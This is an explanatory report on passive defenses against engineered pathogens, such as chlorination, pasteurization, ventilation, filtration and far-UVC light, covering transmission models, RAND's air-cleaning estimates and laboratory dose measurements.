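# Passive Population-Wide Defenses Against Engineered Pathogens and How Fast They Spread

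## What passive defenses are and why engineered pathogens make them matter

A passive defense is a measure that protects people from infection without any action on their part. Chlorinated tap water is the standard example, because the waterworks kills the microbes before the water reaches the house. Pasteurized milk, food safety rules, sewers, ventilation standards and lamps that disinfect indoor air work the same way. Most of these measures are old. After nineteenth-century bacteriologists showed that microbes cause diseases such as cholera, towns and states in the industrial countries built sewers and long-distance water supplies and began to regulate food, according to Scientific American's *In the Fight against Infectious Disease, Social Changes Are the New Medicine*.

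The renewed interest in passive defenses comes largely from people who study pandemics and biological weapons. A vaccine or drug usually works against a particular microbe, which someone must first find and study before manufacturing the remedy. Systems that clean water and air don't depend on those steps. If an engineered pathogen (one that somebody has deliberately altered or built) began to spread, systems already installed would be running before anyone had identified the disease. It is much less clear how much they would achieve and whether enough of them can be installed in time.

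### Who has to act

The term "passive" comes from injury research. In the early 1960s William Haddon, a physician who later ran the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, began to sort public health measures by how much they require individuals to do. He called those that require a lot "active" and those that require nothing "passive", as he recalled in 1980 (Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*). Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, defined passive measures as those that "do not require individual cooperation in order to be effective". Purifying the public water supply is passive, they wrote, and requiring people to boil their own water is active.

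Haddon preferred passive measures because people so often fail to do their part, and seat belt research gave his field good evidence of this. When researchers showed a professional television campaign for seat belts on one of a town's two cable systems, belt use did not rise. Warning buzzers in 1972 cars made no substantial difference either. The 1974 models would not start until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order, yet only about half of drivers in those cars wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars. This evidence concerns seat belts, not microbes, and Haddon's broader claim that passive measures are far more effective across public health rested on the experience of health agencies, not on a trial. Still, the evidence is discouraging for pandemic plans that depend on everyone wearing a mask properly.

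*A Framework for Public Health Action* (Frieden, 2010) offers a test for measures that are harder to classify than tap water. It ranks health measures in a five-level pyramid and puts clean water on a level where people "would have to expend significant effort not to benefit". Chlorinated tap water passes easily, since a household would have to buy bottled water or sink a well to avoid it. Pasteurization also passes, because the law requires dairies to pasteurize milk and a person who wants raw milk has to go looking for it.

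A mask is not a passive defense, because it does nothing until somebody puts it on. Vaccination comes closer. Haddon praised it for needing no continuing change in behavior, but a vaccination program has to reach people one at a time, which is why Frieden puts it on a separate level from clean water. Vaccination may also protect neighbors who never turn up for the injection, but it is not a passive defense, because the person being vaccinated has to.

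A portable air cleaner is a borderline case of a passive defense. In a classroom, it protects every child, including those who haven't noticed it. But some people find the fan noisy, and if a teacher turns it off, the children lose the protection, so it is passive only if it is left on. A filter inside the building's ducts is more clearly passive, while a window that somebody must remember to open is not passive at all.

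A passive defense is passive for the people it protects, but staff must keep dosing the chlorine, replacing the filters and inspecting the dairy for as long as the protection is to last. It moves the work from millions of people to a small number of firms and agencies, which may not want it. Haddon complained that the US government had spent more than twelve years fighting over whether carmakers should have to provide automatic crash protection. Frieden similarly observes that measures that change everyone's surroundings, such as fluoridated water and smoke-free laws, tend to be effective but politically difficult, whereas few people object to leaflets.

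### The comparison with fire

Fire safety offers a precedent for this shift of burden. Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire-fighting* (2022) begins with the great fires that burned large parts of New York, Boston, Chicago, Baltimore and other North American cities between 1760 and 1904. US fire departments still respond to about 1,000 home fires a day, but those fires very rarely spread to the building next door. This is partly because alarms get fires reported around 20 minutes sooner on average, and fire departments aim to get the first engine there in a little over five minutes. Alarms and engines help only after a fire starts, whereas fire-resistant walls, limits on timber and rules about hidden spaces between floors are already in place. The United States spends far more on making buildings and products fire-safe than on fire departments.

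Surveillance and testing detect outbreaks, vaccines and drugs are used to respond to them, and treated water and clean air passively limit their spread. Countries have built good passive defenses against waterborne disease but have relied mostly on vaccines and drugs for other diseases.

Such protection can also come slowly, as the history of fire safety shows. After Chicago burned in 1871, people in working-class districts feared that proposed limits on wooden buildings would make houses more expensive, and their opposition weakened the limits. Rules to stop fire from spreading between buildings came well before rules to protect the people inside, partly because insurers had more to gain from stopping the spread. In 1946, a fire killed 119 people in the Winecoff Hotel, which was supposedly fire-safe.

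Fire engineers and Haddon use the word "passive" differently. In fire engineering, a wall is passive and a sprinkler is active, because the sprinkler has to go off. By Haddon's criterion, the sprinkler is passive, as an airbag is, because the people in the building don't have to do anything. A mask is active by the same criterion, because somebody has to wear it. Works in Progress nevertheless lists better protective equipment under passive protection, presumably because a mask is a barrier.

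### Routes of infection, and the one without a wall

Each passive defense blocks a particular route by which microbes reach people.

| Route | How people catch the infection | Passive defenses | Active alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Drinking water that carries sewage or other contamination | Sewers; filtration and chlorination at the waterworks | Boiling water at home |
| Food | Eating or drinking contaminated milk, meat or produce | Pasteurization; hygiene rules for farms, factories and restaurants | Thorough cooking; washing produce |
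| Air | Breathing in particles that an infected person has exhaled | Ventilation; filters; germicidal ultraviolet light | Masks; keeping away from other people |
| Surfaces | Touching a contaminated object, then the mouth, nose or eyes | Routine cleaning by staff; doors and taps that need no touch | Washing hands |

Chlorinating tap water doesn't stop infections that spread through the air, and none of the defenses in the table help much against infections that spread by sex, blood or insect bites.

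Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. A HEPA filter removes nearly all fine particles from the air passing through it. Upper-room ultraviolet uses germicidal lamps, usually at 254 nanometers, that shine only above people's heads and disinfect the air as it circulates. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of roughly 200 to 235 nanometers, usually 222, that manufacturers intend for occupied rooms. Its appeal is that the outer layer of dead skin cells absorbs it before it reaches living tissue.

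Biosecurity researchers widely regard air as the route of infection that rich countries are least protected against. In *The Four Pillars*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that the lungs expose a large surface to the air, people cannot stop breathing for more than a moment, and water, food and surfaces are easier to sterilize. Past pandemics fit his view. Works in Progress counts five since 1900 that killed at least 100,000 people in the United States: three influenza pandemics, Covid-19 and HIV/AIDS. Four of the five were respiratory, and none spread through water or food.

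That describes places with working pipes. When Frieden wrote in 2010, more than 900 million people had no clean drinking water and about 2.5 billion had no adequate sanitation. For them, water was still a poorly defended route for disease too.

### Measuring protection

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, ten cases lead to twenty and then to forty. If R is 0.8, a hundred cases lead to eighty, then sixty-four, and the outbreak shrinks. So a defense can fail to stop many infections and still end an outbreak if it helps bring R below 1.

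Engineers measure a treatment's effectiveness in log reductions. One log reduction is a tenfold cut in live microbes, so a 3-log treatment removes or kills 99.9% of them. A 4-log treatment leaves a tenth as many survivors as a 3-log treatment, although the percentage removed or killed rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%.

Equivalent air changes per hour (eACH) measure how much a device or system cleans the air in a room, whether by replacing, filtering or disinfecting it. One eACH has the same effect as supplying one room volume of pathogen-free air per hour, so a room of 200 cubic meters that gets 500 cubic meters of clean air an hour has 2.5 eACH. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, recommends this level for all vital workplaces in the United States during a severe outbreak.

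These numbers matter little if coverage is low. Coverage is the share of people, places or supply that a defense protects at a given date. An excellent filter in one building out of twenty does nothing for the other nineteen. The history of passive defenses is mostly a history of coverage and of adoption lag, the years between the first demonstration that a defense works in practice and the date it reaches a stated coverage.

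### Why a deliberate attack sharpens the case

Vaccines, drugs and targeted tests depend on knowing the pathogen. A PCR test, the kind used for Covid-19, looks for a genetic sequence that has already been identified, so it cannot detect a new threat. About 26 families of viruses infect humans, according to Works in Progress, and in 2022 around half of those families had no licensed vaccine for any of their viruses.

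They also take time, and an outbreak grows while people work on them. Researchers posted the first complete genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020, when it had probably been circulating for two or three months. Early infections in Hubei province doubled about every 2.5 days. At that rate, one new infection a day becomes a million a day in fifty days. Before Covid-19, the fastest anyone had produced a vaccine from scratch was four years, for mumps, as Scientific American notes. Covid-19 vaccines came much faster, but their designers had a head start from earlier work on a related coronavirus, MERS.

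Nobody can count on such a head start against an attacker. Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, argues that defenses which hold up against blind evolution will fail against a competent opponent who can study them first, and that much of the medical and political establishment puts too much faith in better vaccines and drugs. Nobody can be sure they will fail. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, a forum post that sides with Esvelt, notes that no law of physics prevents people from developing and distributing a vaccine within a day, that vaccines covering a whole family of viruses may become possible, and that several imperfect layers are better than one. These are good reasons to keep working on medicines, but they rest on hopes about what medicine may be able to do, and an engineered pathogen might arrive before those hopes are met.

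Passive defenses do not wait for a diagnosis. Haddon pointed out in 1980 that pasteurization and water purification control disease even when nobody knows which pathogens would otherwise have reached the public. Biosecurity researchers now call this property pathogen-agnostic: the defense works against many microbes without anyone first knowing which one is spreading. (It does not follow that the defense works equally well against all of them. Microbes differ in how much chlorine, heat or ultraviolet light it takes to kill them.)

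The other advantage is that the defense is already running when the first case appears. The forum post suggests that widespread far-UVC could in theory end an outbreak that nobody noticed. For that to happen, R would have to be below 1 with the lamps on and everyone behaving normally. The post's author, who used to work on far-UVC, admits to a probable bias.

Even so, little besides passive defenses seems likely to help early in a "silent" outbreak, in which a pathogen infects much of the population before anyone shows visible symptoms. Patel and colleagues consider this scenario and propose early detection. But until detection succeeds, no one has a reason to put on a respirator or stay at home, and people have only the protection their buildings already provide.

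AI may let more people attempt a biological attack. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) reports that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. *Biosecurity Strategy* (Scharfman and Strahle, 2026) also warns that AI tools can improve much faster than anyone can build physical defenses.

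### The four pillars

The best-known plan for defending against unknown pathogens is what Snyder-Beattie calls the four pillars. It starts from the physical constraint that any pathogen must enter a human body to harm it. The pillars are personal protective equipment; "biohardening", his term for physical barriers and sterilization in buildings; early-warning systems that can detect any pathogen; and medical countermeasures developed quickly once scientists have identified the threat. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the fourth is ready.

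Snyder-Beattie sets a target for each of the first three. Most of the world's critical workers should be able to get a reusable respirator within 24 hours. A randomly chosen group of people should be able to retrofit a building within two weeks, using existing or stockpiled materials, and reach 3 to 5 logs of protection. And the world should recognize a new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most people. Snyder-Beattie thinks all this might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than a billion dollars. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, his team believes the whole plan could cut the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. He calls it a hypothesis, and the 80,000 Hours interviewer found parts of it "crazy-sounding".

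Very little of this is passive. People have to wear respirators, and a family has to turn its own furnace fan into an air filter. The RAND study's main proposal for a fast-spreading outbreak also pairs air cleaning with a stockpile of respirators for vital workers, and the study assumes wide public compliance throughout. Only the permanently installed part of biohardening, such as filters in the ducts and lamps on the ceiling, protects people without their doing or knowing anything. Speed is probably the reason for the emphasis on equipment that people have to use. A government can stockpile thirty million respirators within a year or two, and no country has ever refitted its buildings that quickly.

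## Transmission models and how much cleaning stops an outbreak

Engineers can calculate fairly easily how air cleaning changes the chance of catching an infection in one room. Predicting whether it will stop an outbreak is harder, because people move between rooms, many of which will have no extra air cleaning.

### Infection risk in one room

Modelers usually use the Wells-Riley equation for a single room. It measures infectiousness in quanta. According to *Calculating the potential for within-flight transmission of influenza A (H1N1)*, William Wells defined a quantum in 1934 as the number of infectious airborne particles needed to infect 63% of the susceptible people exposed to them. Riley and colleagues later developed the equation while studying a measles outbreak, according to *Preventing Airborne Disease Transmission*, a review of hospital ventilation. A quantum may be a few microbes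 or many, depending on the disease, but a modeler can use the equation without knowing the number.

Suppose that I infectious people in a room each breathe out q quanta an hour, and that the room gets Q cubic meters of pathogen-free air an hour. If the air is thoroughly mixed, the clean air removes quanta at a rate of Q times their concentration, C. The concentration rises until removal matches supply, at which point QC = Iq, so C = Iq/Q. Someone who breathes p cubic meters of air an hour for t hours then inhales, on average, n quanta:

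n = Iqpt/Q

This is only an average, because infectious particles drift about at random and some people inhale more of them than others. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare random events, the chance of inhaling no quanta at all is exp(−n), meaning the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −n. Everyone else becomes infected, so the probability of infection, P, is

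P = 1 − exp(−Iqpt/Q)

An average dose of one quantum gives a P of 63%, which is where the odd-looking figure in Wells's definition comes from.

Suppose, for example, that one infectious person emits 25 quanta an hour in a room of 200 cubic meters, about the size of a classroom. The others each breathe 0.5 cubic meters of air an hour and stay for six hours. Iqpt is 25 × 0.5 × 6 = 75, and Q is 200 times the number of equivalent air changes per hour.

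| eACH | Clean air (cubic meters an hour) | Average quanta inhaled | Risk per person | Expected infections among 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.375 | 31% | 6.3 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 0.15 | 14% | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 0.063 | 6% | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 0.031 | 3% | 0.6 |

Going from 1 to 6 eACH lowers each person's risk by 25 percentage points, but adding another 6 eACH lowers it by only 3 more. Doubling the clean air always halves the dose, but when the risk is already small, halving the dose lowers it only slightly.

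In this example, 12 eACH brings the expected number of new infections below one. That would shrink an outbreak if the infectious person spent one day in this room and met nobody elsewhere. If they came back the next day, the expected number would be about 1.2.

The first few air changes reduce risk less when the infected person is very infectious. If the person in the example had emitted 250 quanta an hour, the risk would be 98% at 1 eACH, 85% at 2 and 27% at 12. This is because halving a dose of several quanta can still leave enough to infect someone.

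The risk therefore depends heavily on q, which is poorly known. *Impact of ventilation on transmission risk and reproduction number of viruses* (2026), a study from South India, used 3.2 quanta an hour for influenza patients who shed little virus and 68 for those who shed a lot. In the room above, at 1 eACH, those values give risks of 5% and 64%. For the Covid-19 virus, the same study used 4 and 28, so the 25 in the example is toward the high end.

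The equation also assumes that the air is well mixed and that the concentration of quanta has reached a steady level. *Performance of five dynamic models in predicting tuberculosis incidence in three prisons* (2025) lists both assumptions as limitations. Somebody sitting next to the infectious person breathes more concentrated air than somebody by the far wall. The well-mixed assumption therefore tends to overstate the benefit of air cleaning, since a filter in the corner can do little to reduce exposure during a face-to-face conversation. The steady-state assumption, by contrast, overstates risk. If the room starts the morning with clean air, quanta take time to build up, and allowing for this lowers the 31% risk at 1 eACH to about 27%. At 6 eACH it makes almost no difference.

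### From a room to a population

Let R0 be the reproduction number when nobody is immune and nobody has taken any precautions. Suppose that a share f of all transmission happens in places that somebody has fitted with a defense, and that the defense cuts transmission there by a fraction e. An infected person still infects R0(1 − f) people in untreated places, plus R0f(1 − e) in treated ones. Adding them up gives

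R = R0(1 − fe)

R is below 1 when fe is greater than 1 − 1/R0, where f is the share of places treated and e is the fraction by which treatment cuts transmission in them. If R0 is 3, fe must exceed two-thirds, so if treatment cuts transmission by 80%, more than 83% of places need it. If R0 is 1.5, fe must exceed only one-third, so more than 42% of places need the same treatment. If R0 is 5 or more, an 80% cut can't bring R below 1 even if every place is treated.

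Here f is a share of transmission, which may be quite different from a share of buildings or floor space. A crowded bar contributes much more to f than a warehouse with four workers. A program that started with the most crowded places would therefore cover a larger share of transmission than of buildings, but each building added after those would increase f by less.

### Homes, close contact and partial coverage

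Suppose that a third of transmission happens at home, and that a government treats every indoor space except homes. With an R0 of 3, cutting transmission in the treated spaces by 80% lowers R to 1.4. Better equipment that cuts it by 95% lowers R to 1.1, and even a perfect cut lowers R only to 1.0, because each infected person still infects an average of one other person at home. If the government treats only enough public places to cover half of the transmission outside homes, the 80% cut leaves R at 2.2.

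Close contact lowers e instead. If 30% of the transmission in treated places happens at too close a range for cleaning the room's air to affect it, an 80% cut in the rest reduces transmission in those places by only 56%. With an R0 of 1.5, the required f rises from 42% to 60%. With an R0 of 3, it rises to 119%, which is impossible.

Partial coverage still slows an outbreak. Starting from one case, ten rounds of infection at an R of 3 produce about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round, compared with about 2,700 at an R of 2.2 and 29 at 1.4. Slower growth could give people much more time to notice the disease and make respirators or vaccines. Partial coverage does less to limit the number of people who eventually catch the disease. In the simplest epidemic models, where everyone mixes with everyone and nobody intervenes, about 94% of people eventually catch it at an R of 3, about 80% at 2 and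 about 58% at 1.5.

A much more detailed model shows the same pattern. In *Building Ventilation as an Effective Disease Intervention Strategy*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2016) simulated an idealized Hong Kong with 6.9 million people and 2.9 million indoor spaces. They gave each group, such as office workers or students, a daily schedule and calculated infections in each space with the Wells-Riley equation. They assumed an imaginary disease that spreads only through the air, with an R0 of about 4 in their middle case. They then raised ventilation to 5 air changes an hour in different sets of places.

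| Places raised to 5 air changes an hour | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Classrooms only | 93% |
| Offices only | 93% |
| Homes only | 52% |
| Homes and offices | 37% |
| Homes, classrooms and offices | 19% |
| All indoor locations | 0.3% |

Improving the air only in offices delayed the peak from day 154 to day 186 but barely changed how many people caught the disease. Homes mattered most, partly because people spend many hours there and partly because in the model nearly half of patients isolate there. Improving the air in restaurants, shops, transport and other public places, as well as in homes, classrooms and offices, cut infections from 19% to almost nothing, as expected near the threshold where R reaches 1.

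That near-elimination depended on how contagious the disease was. When Gao and colleagues raised R0 to about 5.8, 5 air changes an hour everywhere still left 34% of people infected. When they lowered it to about 2.2, treating homes, classrooms and offices was enough to stop the outbreak.

These results are for a simplified city, in which everyone in a group keeps the same timetable and friends never visit each other. They still raise doubts about plans that cover only public buildings. Gao and colleagues suggest that homes could reach 5 air changes an hour if people opened their windows. That may well be true, but a defense that depends on people opening windows is not passive.

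### Where RAND's 2.5 eACH comes from

Patel and colleagues set themselves a different goal in their RAND study. They worked out what would keep essential services running until a vaccine arrived, and took this to mean keeping more than half of the country's vital workers from being incapacitated. (They call the 50% threshold arbitrary.) They considered three scenarios:

- **Fast:** a lethal airborne pathogen spreads rapidly from person to person.
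- **Silent:** an airborne pathogen spreads widely before anyone has visible symptoms.
- **Saturating:** an airborne pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment.

Patel and colleagues modeled pathogens close to the worst case and a response close to the best. In the fast scenario, the authorities recognize the threat at the first death and act at once. Everyone except vital workers stops meeting people from other households. Vital workers never miss work out of fear or to look after relatives, and a vaccine is available to the whole population 130 days after detection. Patel and colleagues calculated that half of an estimated 16 million vital workers would still be infected by day 79, using the growth rate of Covid-19 in Hubei after the lockdown there.

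To find out what would protect them, they used a version of the Wells-Riley model that includes respirators. The infectious person's respirator reduces what gets into the air, the air cleaning removes some of the rest, and the healthy worker's respirator reduces what he or she inhales. These effects multiply. For their severe pathogen and heavily exposed workers, Patel and colleagues found that

(protection from the wearer's respirator) × (protection from the infectious person's respirator) × (air changes per hour) must be at least 100,000.

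They assumed a reusable rubber half-mask that cuts the particles passing in each direction by a factor of 200. If both the infected person and the person exposed wear one, the masks together cut exposure by a factor of 200 × 200 = 40,000. Reaching a total reduction of 100,000 then requires clean air to cut exposure by a further factor of 2.5. They estimated that supplying this much clean air to every vital workplace would take about 10 million portable air cleaners.

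The 2.5 eACH requirement is low because respirators provide almost all of the protection. If infectious workers took their respirators off and healthy ones kept theirs on, the same calculation would require 500 eACH. With no respirators, it would require 100,000, which no building could supply. If one worker removes a respirator for five minutes of an eight-hour shift, its average protection falls from 200 to about 65, and the room needs about 7.7 eACH even if everyone else keeps theirs on. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nobody takes a respirator off indoors at work, even to eat or drink.

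The requirement is also less strict than it looks in one respect. It limits the average worker to one infectious dose over the whole outbreak, but if particles arrive at random, an average of one dose still infects 63% of people. On the other hand, Patel and colleagues set the limit for people such as hospital staff who spend 1,000 hours near infectious patients, and most workers would inhale much less. They rounded most of their inputs to the nearest power of ten and did not reconcile this room calculation with their epidemic growth rate. The calculation doesn't show that 2.5 eACH is the level at which R falls below 1, and it doesn't set a standard for buildings where people don't wear respirators.

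For the silent scenario, Patel and colleagues concluded that running air cleaning and respirators before anyone detects the pathogen might work in mild cases but might not be reliable in the worst ones, because people who see no threat will continue to have close contact, however clean the air is. Because of this same close-contact limit on e, they focus on early detection. For the saturating scenario, they propose pressurized shelters with filtered air, and mainly recommend research into whether such shelters would work.

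### Estimates for mass deployment

An often-repeated estimate from the nonprofits 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities is that ideal adoption of ventilation, filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light in all US public buildings would reduce the transmission of respiratory illnesses across the population by 30% to 75%, with a median of 52.5%. Public buildings here include offices, schools, gyms, theaters and restaurants as well as government property.

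The range is wide enough to determine whether an outbreak stops. A 30% cut in transmission brings R below 1 only if R0 is under about 1.4. A 52.5% cut works up to an R0 of 2.1, and a 75% cut up to 4.

The first version of the report, which 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities published in 2023 and have since replaced, shows the reasoning most clearly. They assumed that 95% of transmission happens indoors, that 80% happens in public spaces and that good air cleaning cuts transmission there by 90%. Multiplying the three gives a 68% reduction in total transmission. They called the calculation "extremely rough" and published the wider range after expert reviewers asked for confidence intervals. The median is exactly halfway between the ends of that range, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Later reports on germicidal ultraviolet light quote the same range, so they don't provide a second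 estimate.

The 80% share of transmission in public spaces looks like the weakest of the three inputs. In the Hong Kong model, the highest infection risks were in homes. If the share were only 50%, the same multiplication would give 43% instead of 68%. The 90% is also generous, because it assumes ideal adoption and allows for few infections at close range.

More formal models haven't settled the matter. Of those that 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities reviewed, one found that ventilation of up to 12 air changes an hour would bring the R0 of a hypothetical virus from about 10 to below 1. Another found that 15 extra air changes would cut R0 by 60% to 80%, which would leave the same virus with an R of 2 to 4. Both combined the Wells-Riley equation with a standard epidemic model but didn't simulate people moving between homes, schools and workplaces. *Modelling the public-health impact of indoor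 air quality interventions*, a preprint from June 2026, does simulate such movement but still describes the population-level impact as "poorly quantified".

Air cleaning can help stop an outbreak when combined with other measures. With an R0 of 3, a 52.5% cut in transmission brings R to about 1.4, and another measure that prevented 30% of the remaining infections would bring it to just under 1. If the estimate is roughly right, combining measures this way is probably more realistic than relying on air cleaning alone to stop a very contagious pathogen. But this calculation, too, assumes that the measures don't overlap and that people don't change their behavior. People who hear that their office has safe air may go to work with a cough, and people frightened by an outbreak may stop going to restaurants, which moves transmission out of treated places and into homes.

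No model can supply f and e for a disease that nobody has seen yet, because they depend on how much of the spread happens at close range, how much of the pathogen infected people shed, and where they shed it. Laboratory tests can measure how fast a lamp or filter clears microbes from the air, but not how many infections it prevents.

Measuring e in real buildings is difficult because people in a treated building also catch infections elsewhere, as *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* points out. If pupils catch 40% of their colds at school and air cleaning halves transmission there, their colds fall by only about 20%, and a small trial could easily miss that drop.

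## Laboratory tests of chlorine, heat, filters and ultraviolet light

Chlorine, heat, filters and ultraviolet light are pathogen-agnostic because they act on features that microbes share. Chlorine oxidizes their proteins and membranes, heat unfolds their proteins, and ultraviolet light damages their proteins and genetic material. A filter catches particles according to size, whatever they contain. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* that installing such broad defenses also doesn't reveal to an attacker which threats the defenders fear most.

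The dose needed still varies a lot between organisms. In general, parasites that form tough cysts withstand more chlorine than most bacteria and viruses, and bacterial spores survive heat that kills other bacteria. Much of the laboratory work consists of measuring these doses.

### Chlorine and contact time

Waterworks measure chlorination by CT, the concentration of chlorine remaining in the water (in milligrams per liter) multiplied by the contact time in minutes. Half as much chlorine for twice as long has roughly the same effect. The values below, from the Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Canadian Drinking Water Quality*, are for a 3-log reduction of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite, in water at 0.5 °C.

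| Chlorine remaining (mg/L) | CT at pH 6 | CT at pH 7 | CT at pH 8 | CT at pH 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 141 | 200 | 286 | 407 |
| 1.0 | 148 | 210 | 304 | 437 |
| 1.2 | 152 | 215 | 313 | 451 |

At 1 mg/L of chlorine and pH 7, the water needs 210 minutes of contact. At pH 9 it needs more than seven hours, because most of the chlorine turns into a weaker disinfectant in alkaline water. Doubling the chlorine from 0.6 to 1.2 mg/L at pH 7 cuts the time by slightly less than half, from 333 minutes to 179, because the required CT rises slightly with concentration.

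Chlorine takes longer to disinfect near-freezing water than warmer water. Chlorination that meets the CT values for the parasite *Giardia* also inactivates more than 99.99% of viruses. But *Cryptosporidium*, the parasite behind Milwaukee's 1993 outbreak, survives ordinary chlorination.

The American tables come from a federal manual of October 1989, which the Maryland Department of the Environment's *CT Values for Inactivation of Giardia and Viruses* (1998) reprints. To use them, a plant must measure the water's remaining chlorine, temperature and pH, and the flow in the busiest hour, every day, according to the EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (1999). Flow matters because water spends the least time in the tank when demand is highest.

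### Pasteurization

Pasteurization also takes less time at higher strength, but a small rise in temperature shortens it far more than a small rise in chlorine shortens disinfection. California's *Food and Agricultural Code section 34001*, as published by Public.Law, allows dairies to hold milk at 145 °F (63 °C) for 30 minutes or at 161 °F (72 °C) for 15 seconds. The extra 9 °C cuts the time 120-fold. *Pasteurization and Aseptic Processing* lists even hotter options, including 89 °C for one second and 90 °C for half a second.

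Fat and sugar help microbes survive heating, so richer or sweetened products need at least 150 °F for the 30-minute process. The dairy must bring every particle of milk to the required temperature and keep it there for the full time, since a small stream of cooler milk could contaminate the rest. The design of the equipment is therefore as important as the temperature and time. A dairy can check the process with a thermometer and a clock, without testing for any particular microbe.

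### What filters catch

A HEPA filter removes at least 99.97% (about 3.5 logs) of particles 0.3 micrometers across, the size it catches least well. Larger particles are too heavy to follow the air as it bends around the fibers, and smaller ones jitter so much that they hit the fibers. A single virus is usually only 0.05 to 0.1 micrometers across, but its small size doesn't make it harder to catch, and viruses in the air often travel inside larger particles.

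The 99.97% applies to air that passes through the filter, which may be a small part of the room's air. Lerner and colleagues cite an experiment in which one air change through a HEPA filter cleared 85% of airborne Covid-19 virus, while seven air changes, which took about 35 minutes, cleared 99.97%. A filter's eACH depends on both the airflow and the fraction of particles it catches. A portable cleaner that delivers 300 cubic feet of clean air a minute provides 10 eACH in a 15-by-15-foot room with an 8-foot ceiling.

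A less efficient filter can therefore clean a room faster if more air goes through it. MERV-13, a grade that many building managers adopted during Covid-19, catches over 90% of particles larger than one micrometer but less than 75% of those between 0.3 and one micrometer. Most existing building fans are too weak to push enough air through a HEPA filter, and some struggle even with MERV-13. In one simulated office, a finer MERV-15 filter in the ducts cleaned the air only as much as 1.37 extra air changes an hour would.

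### Ultraviolet dose and survival

For ultraviolet light, the dose D is the intensity of the light multiplied by the time it shines, usually in millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²). If each small addition to the dose inactivates the same fraction of the remaining microbes, the surviving fraction S is

S = exp(−kD)

where k measures how susceptible the microbe is. Every tenfold reduction then takes the same additional dose, 2.3/k.

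Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, measured k for two coronaviruses that cause colds, 229E and OC43. At Columbia University, they passed a mist of virus in front of a 222-nanometer lamp for about 20 seconds, collected it and tested whether it could still infect human lung cells. They found a k of 4.1 cm²/mJ for 229E and 5.9 cm²/mJ for OC43 (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.1).

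Inactivating 99.9% of OC43 means reducing S to 0.001, which takes a dose D of ln(1000)/5.9, or about 1.2 mJ/cm². The international guideline limit for human exposure is 23 mJ/cm² over eight hours, or 2.9 mJ/cm² an hour. At that intensity, delivering the dose takes about 25 minutes. Multiplying k by the hourly dose gives the rate at which the light removes live virus, 5.9 × 2.9 ≈ 17 per hour, which in a well-mixed room is 17 eACH.

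The accuracy of that answer depends on k, and estimates of k have changed a great deal. The same laboratory's earlier influenza data, in Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018), *Far-UVC light*, gave a k of 1.8, which would mean only about 5 eACH. Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2022), in *Inactivation Rates for Airborne Human Coronavirus by Low Doses*, then modeled the airflow and light inside the apparatus and roughly doubled the estimate for OC43, to 12.4. By 2024 the laboratory's estimate for influenza had risen to 20.

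Part of the jump comes from a different test for live virus and part from a different curve, which allows for a small share of virus that the light inactivates more slowly. On the new curve, the dose needed for a 90% reduction in influenza falls about ninefold, from 1.3 to about 0.14 mJ/cm², but the dose for a 99.9% reduction falls only about twofold, from 3.8 to 1.8 mJ/cm².

None of these experiments used the Covid-19 virus in air. *UV222 disinfection of SARS-CoV-2 in solution* tested that virus at 222 nanometers, but in liquid, so its results may understate how quickly the light would inactivate it in air.

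### Room-sized tests

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in a 32-cubic-meter chamber at the University of Leeds with three air changes an hour. The researchers released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously and sampled the air before and after switching on far-UVC lamps in the ceiling. They chose this bacterium partly because bench tests had shown it to be less sensitive to far-UVC than influenza or the two coronaviruses.

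As in the Wells-Riley calculation, the concentration from a constant source is inversely proportional to the total cleaning rate. If ventilation provides V air changes an hour and the lamps add the equivalent of U more, the fraction remaining is V/(V + U). When V is 3 and 8% remains, U is about 35.

| Lamps | Highest 8-hour dose at 1.7 meters (mJ/cm²) | Reduction in live bacteria | Added eACH |
|---|---|---|---|
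| Five, high | 415 | 98.4% | 184 |
| One, high | 415 | 93.7% | about 45 |
| Five, medium | 26.5 | 92.0% | 35 |
| Five, low | 2.65 | 28.7% | about 1 |

The 184 eACH figure is far-UVC's best-known number, but it is imprecise because so few bacteria remained that a small change in the count greatly alters the result. Eadie and colleagues give a range of 128 to 322. The medium setting is a better guide to what an installer might do under the international limit of 23 mJ/cm², since its peak dose was only slightly above that limit and its average was far below. Even at that setting, the lamps did better than a portable air cleaner, which would have provided 6 to 16 eACH in the same chamber.

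Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024), in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, tested far-UVC lamps in an occupied room at Columbia where staff clean mouse cages. The cleaning stirs up large amounts of a mouse norovirus that is harmless to people, so the researchers did not need to release any virus. Over four months, they ran four ceiling lamps on alternate weeks and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air samples with the lamps on.

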